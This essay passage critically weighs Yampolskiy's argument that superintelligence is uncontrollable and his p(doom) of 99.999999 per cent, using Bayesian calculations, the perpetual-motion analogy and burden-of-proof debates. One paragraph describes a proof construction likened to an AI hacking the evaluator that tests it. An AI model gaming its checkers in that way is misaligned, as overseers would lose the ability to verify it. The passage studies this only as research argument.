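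Further results can even be a reason to trust a style of argument less. Bovens and Hartmann found that if an instrument is probably unreliable and tends to give positive reports regardless of the truth, a second positive report about a different consequence of a hypothesis can lower the hypothesis's probability. Arguments from perfection are somewhat like this instrument. The "Disobey!" paradox applies to people as well as to AI, and by Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers, even a program for noughts and crosses can't be verified with complete certainty. Because such arguments yield the same impossibility for harmless systems and dangerous ones, they can't help anyone tell the two apart.

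These models simplify a good deal. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both of them an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information. The premise that control needs perfect tools could also be partly true. Control might need tools that are extremely good but not perfect, and then the theorems would still be some evidence of trouble, but not proof.

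### Testing the claim that each person adds a nine

Yampolskiy told Digital Disruption that another nine has to be added whenever someone has independent reasons for expecting doom. He may have meant that each person knows another way for AI to destroy humanity, or that their agreement is further evidence for the same conclusion.

Taken as evidence, the remark sets a high standard. A probability of 99.999999 per cent is odds of 99,999,999 to 1. From even odds, 26 independent doublings aren't quite enough, and 27 are:

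2²⁶ = 67,108,864

2²⁷ = 134,217,728

Adding a nine to the probability of doom, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the odds by about ten, or a little over three doublings. For one person's reasons to do that, Yampolskiy would have to be ten times as likely to hear them in a doomed world as in a safe one. Most conversations don't seem to provide evidence that strong, because a safe world would have thoughtful pessimists too.

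The number of pessimists also means little without the number of people who disagree with them. In another invented example, 20 per cent of experts expect doom if it is really coming, and 10 per cent expect it if it isn't. Meeting one pessimist doubles the odds, while meeting anyone else multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. After 27 pessimists, a researcher who counts only them reaches eight nines. But if those 27 were among 270 experts, the odds are

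2²⁷ × (8/9)²⁴³ ≈ 0.00005

which is about 20,000 to 1 against doom. Both calculations assume that everyone's opinion is independent, and neither deserves much trust. Yet they use the same 27 people and reach opposite conclusions.

Yampolskiy would probably reply that he is counting arguments rather than people. He told Digital Disruption that there are no compelling arguments on the other side, and that people who call themselves optimists are admitting to a bias. If so, a hopeful expert who offers no new argument shouldn't remove a nine from his probability of doom. The distinction is fair, but it applies equally to pessimists. If someone expects doom because of Rice's theorem, their opinion adds no new evidence for anyone who has already counted that theorem.

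Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people who agree can be connected: they may have the same evidence, have talked to one another, or share a background such as the same training. All three are common among AI safety researchers, who read the same papers and meet at the same conferences. According to Pilditch and colleagues, people tend to overlook the redundancy of opinions based on shared evidence, though they seem better at allowing for shared backgrounds. Pilditch and colleagues also show that the usual mathematical methods work well for a few sources but break down for even a small network of people who talk to each other. There may currently be no way to calculate how many nines of confidence such a community's agreement justifies.

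If each person instead brings a new route to disaster, the routes have to lead to the same outcome to count toward a single probability. Yampolskiy described several routes to Digital Disruption. He said somebody might use AI as a tool to design a virus, which could kill a large number of people but "maybe not all people". He described a risk to all of humanity only from AI agents. The virus might add a lot to the probability of a terrible pandemic, but much less than a nine to the probability of extinction.

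### What a collection of impossibilities leaves out

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If a friend tosses it ten times and gets ten heads, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that it has two heads. But if the friend keeps tossing until ten heads have come up and never mentions tails, a report of ten heads leaves the odds at 1 to 1, because a fair coin would eventually have produced the same report.

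Brcic and Yampolskiy explicitly set out to collect impossibility results. That is a reasonable aim, but the number of results they list is not a sound basis for estimating how dangerous AI is. The number also depends on what they found and chose to include, so a longer list would not mean that AI is more dangerous. They left out many theorems about machine learning because the scope was too narrow, and they are sure that other fields have relevant work they didn't find.

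The survey also includes some positive results, as in its entries on "free lunches" and on switching off an AI. Rational players become predictable again under further restrictions, and designers can avoid corrupted rewards by making simplifying assumptions and cross-checking enough of the signals. A survey of possibility results could include all of these.

Impossibility results and positive results often appear in the same paper. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a gate can't always recognise improvements and that searching for an improvement doesn't avoid the problem, but it also has a theorem on how to restore guarantees. A list of impossibilities would include only the first two results. Yampolskiy's literature search did cover positive results, but he was looking for a proof of safe control, so a result that makes control somewhat easier wouldn't have satisfied him.

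### The case for counting the convergence

The best reply starts from the variety of fields. Logicians, economists, statisticians and control engineers weren't working together, and most weren't thinking about AI, yet all found limits that seem to bear on controlling it. Helgeson, in *The Confirmational Significance of Agreeing Measurements*, observes that agreement between independent measurements is intuitively compelling evidence that a theory is on the right track, but asks exactly what conclusion it supports. The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. He relied on several very different methods that gave about the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and this agreement would have been an astonishing coincidence if atoms didn't exist.

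True theorems, though, can't contradict one another, as Perrin's methods could have. Agreement from practical experience is more telling. People in several fields have learned that measures get gamed, locks get picked and complex software has bugs. They could have found otherwise, so their experience counts as evidence in a way that another corollary of Rice's theorem doesn't.

A shared premise doesn't make a conclusion false. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues used six kinds of test to argue that a substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another is DNA. Critics noticed that all six depended on the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5 per cent protein without the chemical tests detecting it. The criticism was reasonable, but Avery was right about DNA. By contrast, in the 1950s and 1960s other biologists saw the mesosome, a supposed part of bacterial cells,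 under several kinds of microscope, but most scientists now think their sample preparation created it.

Stegenga and Menon conclude that shared assumptions do harm only when they are in serious doubt. Two microscopes may both rely on wave optics, for example, but physicists have confirmed wave optics so thoroughly that sharing it is not a weakness. Yampolskiy's results also share premises, and at least one of these, the focus on the worst case, has strong support. Worst-case thinking can be excessive when errors are random, but a hostile superintelligence would search for the worst case. The proof in *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a new version of the agent that consults the gate and is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The paper calls this the formal counterpart of hacking an evaluator. If an AI could do the same to the people testing it, a checker that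 works almost always might still fail in the cases that matter.

It is possible to put a generous number on all this. If each of the survey's five mechanisms is an independent reason that multiplies the odds of doom by ten, even odds become 100,000 to 1, or 99.999 per cent. Reaching eight nines would require each to multiply the odds by about 40. But if all five depend on one premise with a 95 per cent chance of being true, and have no force otherwise, then

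0.95 × 0.99999 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.975

A sixth mechanism of the same strength would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point to this total, while evidence that raised the probability of the premise from 95 to 99 per cent would add two percentage points.

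## How confident an argument from impossibility can make us

Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. But on the Earth's surface, a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. A navigator who expected 180 would be wrong, even though Euclid's proof is correct.

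Someone can be sure of every proof on Yampolskiy's list and still be wrong about superintelligence. An estimate of p(doom) therefore has to account for the chance that the argument from the theorems to doom contains an error.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Three Oxford researchers worked out how to do this for risks at the other end of the scale. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at, for example, one in a billion. Such a figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

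P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The correction is largest for the most extreme probabilities. Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one in a trillion chance of a mistake in the physics would be 10²⁸ times as large as that.

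Ord and colleagues point out that the correction is symmetric. Doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that the argument from impossibility is sound. If it is, they put p(doom) at 99.999999 per cent. If it is flawed, they still think superintelligence is dangerous and put p(doom) at 20 per cent:

0.95 × 0.99999999 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.96

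The result would still be 96 per cent even if a sound argument made doom certain. The next table shows the result under that assumption for different values of the other two numbers. Its last column uses 70 per cent, the p(doom) that Wright (2026) reports for the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total, if a flaw leaves p(doom) at 20% | Total, if a flaw leaves p(doom) at 70% |
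|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 94% |
| 5% | 96% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.92% | 99.97% |

Yampolskiy accepts that one of his proofs or arguments may be mistaken. "There is always that possibility," he told Digital Disruption. But eight nines leave very little room for it. If a flaw would leave p(doom) at 20 per cent, humanity survives in 80 per cent of the cases where the argument is flawed, so

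0.8 × P(flawed) ≤ 0.00000001

P(flawed) ≤ 0.0000000125

That is one in 80 million. Someone who put forward one such argument every day could make a serious mistake only about once in 219,000 years.

Published research is much less reliable than a p(doom) of 99.999999 per cent would require. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff, who know that a mistake can kill, still get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. A famous theorem that mathematicians have checked for decades is far less likely to be wrong than a typical paper, but an argument from that theorem to the end of the world is new and has been checked much less. If the argument's chance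 of a flaw were as low as one in 1,000, a p(doom) of 99.9 per cent would be defensible, but 99.999999 per cent would not.

Ord and colleagues also divide the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. The navigator's mistake was in the model. In Yampolskiy's argument the theory is mathematical logic and the calculations are the steps of the proofs. The model is the assumption that controlling a real superintelligence requires what the theorems rule out, such as a checker that never makes a mistake about any program. With invented numbers for the theory, the model and the calculations, in that order,

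P(sound) = 0.9999 × 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79

Nearly all the doubt is about whether the model describes the right kind of machine, and checking the proofs again doesn't reduce it. With the error rates used earlier for Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers, eight independent checkers who found no error would leave a one in 200 million chance that a proof contained one.

A separate argument for the same conclusion would help more. If six independent arguments each had a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that all six were flawed would be one in 64 million, which is almost low enough to justify 99.999999 per cent confidence. But Yampolskiy's results share premises, so one false premise could undermine many of them at once.

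### Perpetual motion as a standard of certainty

Yampolskiy's best defence is the comparison with perpetual motion. A physicist who is shown plans for a wheel that drives a mill for ever without fuel doesn't give it a 4 per cent chance of working. If a controlled superintelligence is impossible in the same way, a p(doom) of 96 per cent is far too low.

The formula permits any degree of confidence if the chance of a flaw in the argument is small enough. That chance is tiny for the argument against perpetual motion, which is supported by laws that physicists have tested, a precise statement of what cannot happen, and a long record of failed attempts. The argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled has some of this support, but much less.

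The tested law is the conservation of energy, which engineers test whenever they measure the energy going into and out of an engine or a power station. The nearest equivalent for AI is the observation that complex software always has faults, which is also very well supported. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that some people answer him with "There is no safe software" and ask why he bothers to say something so obvious. But these people are agreeing only that software has faults. Airliner software has bugs, and nearly every flight lands safely. Whether faults eventually add up to a catastrophe depends on how the risk changes over time. Establishing a law that uncontrolled superintelligences destroy their makers would require observations of superintelligences, and there are none.

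Physicists can also say exactly what they rule out. No machine that runs in a cycle can put out more energy than it takes in. A planet circling its star for billions of years doesn't break that rule, and anyone with the right instruments can check whether an inventor's wheel does. AI control has no comparably precise definition. Yampolskiy himself calls the control problem "ill-defined" in *On Controllability of AI*, where he lists more than 30 published definitions. They range from an AI that does "the right thing" to a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Two people could examine the same AI and disagree about whether its makers were safely in control, so they wouldn't know whether they had found a counterexample.

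He also limits the paper to what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for future work. He argues that a solution to the hardest case would also handle the easier ones. That is reasonable, but a failure in the hardest case wouldn't show that the easier ones can't be solved. He expects technology to force people to face the hardest case eventually, but that forecast isn't part of a proof.

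The record of failures is much shorter too. Designs for perpetual motion machines go back at least to the twelfth century, while research on AI safety is only a few decades old. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he knew of no paper or patent that even claims to have a mechanism for controlling superintelligence. This is discouraging, but it also means there are few failed attempts to count.

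Counting failures is a slow way to become certain in any case. A rough guide is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It applies to someone who starts with no idea how likely success is. After n failures and no successes,

P(the next attempt succeeds) = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

It takes 998 failures to reach 99.9 per cent confidence that the next attempt will fail, and almost 100 million to reach 99.999999 per cent. Physicists don't depend on counting failed inventions, because so many ordinary machines have tested the same law, but researchers on AI control have no comparable evidence to draw on.

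### "I can't see any way to do that"

Yudkowsky's two uses of "impossible", a proof from axioms and "I can't see any way to do that", help to show where the comparison with perpetual motion fails. A proof gives certainty about whatever follows from its axioms. The second use describes only what the person looking for a solution can see, which can change quickly. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a report of the speech in The Times and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

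Yampolskiy's argument relies on both kinds of impossibility. Rice's theorem proves from axioms that no checker can be right about every program. Nobody has a similar proof that no combination of imperfect checks, good training and caution could keep people alive. The evidence for this second claim is that neither Yampolskiy nor anyone else has so far seen a way to do it with confidence. A probability with that many nines would be reasonable for the theorem, but p(doom) also depends on the second claim.

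His 2020 paper shows some of this uncertainty. He promises rigorous argument and "where possible mathematical proofs", and says that the control problem is not solvable. In the next paragraph he writes that people "don't know the status of the AI control problem with any degree of confidence". He may have meant the state of knowledge before his paper, but then the paper would have to take readers from no confidence to near-certainty, and several of its main arguments are not rigorous proofs.

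The same paper quotes a warning from Yudkowsky about declaring safe AI impossible. Such a claim covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier". It also covers every possible mind, including human ones, and some humans are kind and wish they were kinder. These humans are not superintelligent, so they don't disprove Yampolskiy's claim, but they show that a mind can care about people.

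Yudkowsky was pessimistic for a different reason. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he thinks it more likely that the problem has a solution and that nobody will find it in time. This is a strong point in favour of a high p(doom), because it means that a flaw in the impossibility argument might not help much. Someone who agrees with him could put p(doom) at 90 per cent even if the argument is flawed:

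0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995

The 90 per cent figure restores most of the confidence that the doubt removed. It is a forecast about how fast researchers will work and how careful companies will be, not the result of a theorem, so it needs its own evidence. If the chance of a flaw is 5 per cent, the forecast would have to be 99.99998 per cent for the overall probability to reach eight nines.

### Who has to prove what

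In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences resolved to stop examining perpetual motion machines and claimed methods of trisecting the angle. Wantzel's proof that an angle cannot in general be trisected with compass and straightedge came 62 years later, and physicists had not yet worked out the laws of thermodynamics. The academy gave no probability of success, and based its decision on the record of failures and the cost of the search, which it said had ruined more than one family.

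Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about AI. His publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, reports his view that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. This view puts the burden of proof on developers rather than their critics.

Societies often place the burden this way when a mistake could be deadly. A regulator won't license a drug until its manufacturer has shown it is safe enough, and a refusal doesn't mean the drug would probably kill the patient. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before, engineers at the company that made its boosters had warned against launching in the cold. They later testified that they had felt pressured to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

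A simple calculation shows why a ban doesn't need a particular p(doom). Suppose that a controlled superintelligence would do as much good as saving 80 million lives, and an uncontrolled one would kill all eight billion people. Building it has a positive expected value only if

p(doom) < 80 million ÷ (80 million + 8 billion) ≈ 1%

People who put p(doom) at 2, 20 or 99.999999 per cent would all favour the same ban, so we can't tell from a good case for the ban which number is right.

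Yampolskiy told Digital Disruption that narrow AI tools, each built for one purpose, could supply most of the financial benefits. If they supplied 99 per cent of the good in this example, only 800,000 lives' worth would depend on superintelligence, and the threshold would fall to about 0.01 per cent. His argument about narrow tools therefore supports a ban more strongly than adding nines to the probability of doom does, though it depends on whether such tools can replace a general system.

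People can also act without settling on a probability. Gowers agreed to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

The missing proof does provide some evidence about whether control is possible. How much depends on how likely someone would have been to find a proof by now if control were possible. Suppose a person starts at even odds and puts that chance at 10 per cent:

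P(control is impossible, given no proof so far) = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

If researchers would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, the answer rises to 91 per cent. The lower estimate seems more accurate for a young field whose researchers don't agree on what they are trying to prove.

The rule also needs a standard that developers could meet. If "proof" means good evidence that the risk is very small, as it does for a drug, the rule permits superintelligence once that evidence exists. If it means proof of perfect safety, the theorems show that no one can provide it, and the rule amounts to a permanent ban. Yampolskiy asks for a permanent ban. He adds in his 2020 paper that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. Inventors have often skipped that step, and the Wright brothers had no proof that their aeroplane would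 fly. But it was reasonable for them to find out by trying, because a crash would have killed only the people nearby.

### Whether the figure is unscientific

Other critics reject putting any number on doom. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked that people who find the question too complicated can "just make up a number". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them to be wrong. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because each one relies on assumptions that nobody can test. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent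 unscientific when she debated him, according to a programme description reposted by seemorerocks in *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*.

Whether Yampolskiy's claim is falsifiable depends on which version he is defending. He told The Great Simplification that after control is lost it is only "a question of time", and no amount of survival could refute a prediction without a deadline. The hundred-year version is easier to test, because a century of living alongside a superintelligence would be very strong evidence against it, though nobody would be left to record the result if it came true. In either version, we can't test how many nines the probability should have, because we can observe only one world. Among 10,000 worlds like ours, a p(doom) of 99.99 per cent implies that one would survive on average, while 99.999999 per cent implies that almost certainly none would.

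The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of existential risk, unlike most forecasts people meet, don't come from a validated model or method. If the two of them predicted an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, they point out, readers would want to see the evidence, because a probability has no authority by itself. They add that governments need to be able to justify costly policies to the public. Both support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a project that collects forecasts about AI.

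*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the Challenger disaster. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but somebody had to decide whether to launch. When a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use imprecise and disputed expert estimates. The paper argues that high stakes lower the bar for taking a warning seriously. It also considers the objection that any imaginary disaster would then justify any precaution, and answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

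This is a good reason to use rough numbers. A government that believes the risk is between 5 and 50 per cent can act on that range without a more precise estimate. But the reply doesn't justify a figure with eight nines, which would be badly wrong if the true chance of survival were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred million.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a more sceptical conclusion from the variation in forecasts, saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two forecasts. A group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 experts, including people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent. The gap is partly due to the different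 outcomes and dates, but even forecasts of the same event vary widely. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. But cluelessness can't be the reason to favour it, because someone with no idea would have no grounds for being more than 99 per cent sure of either survival or doom.
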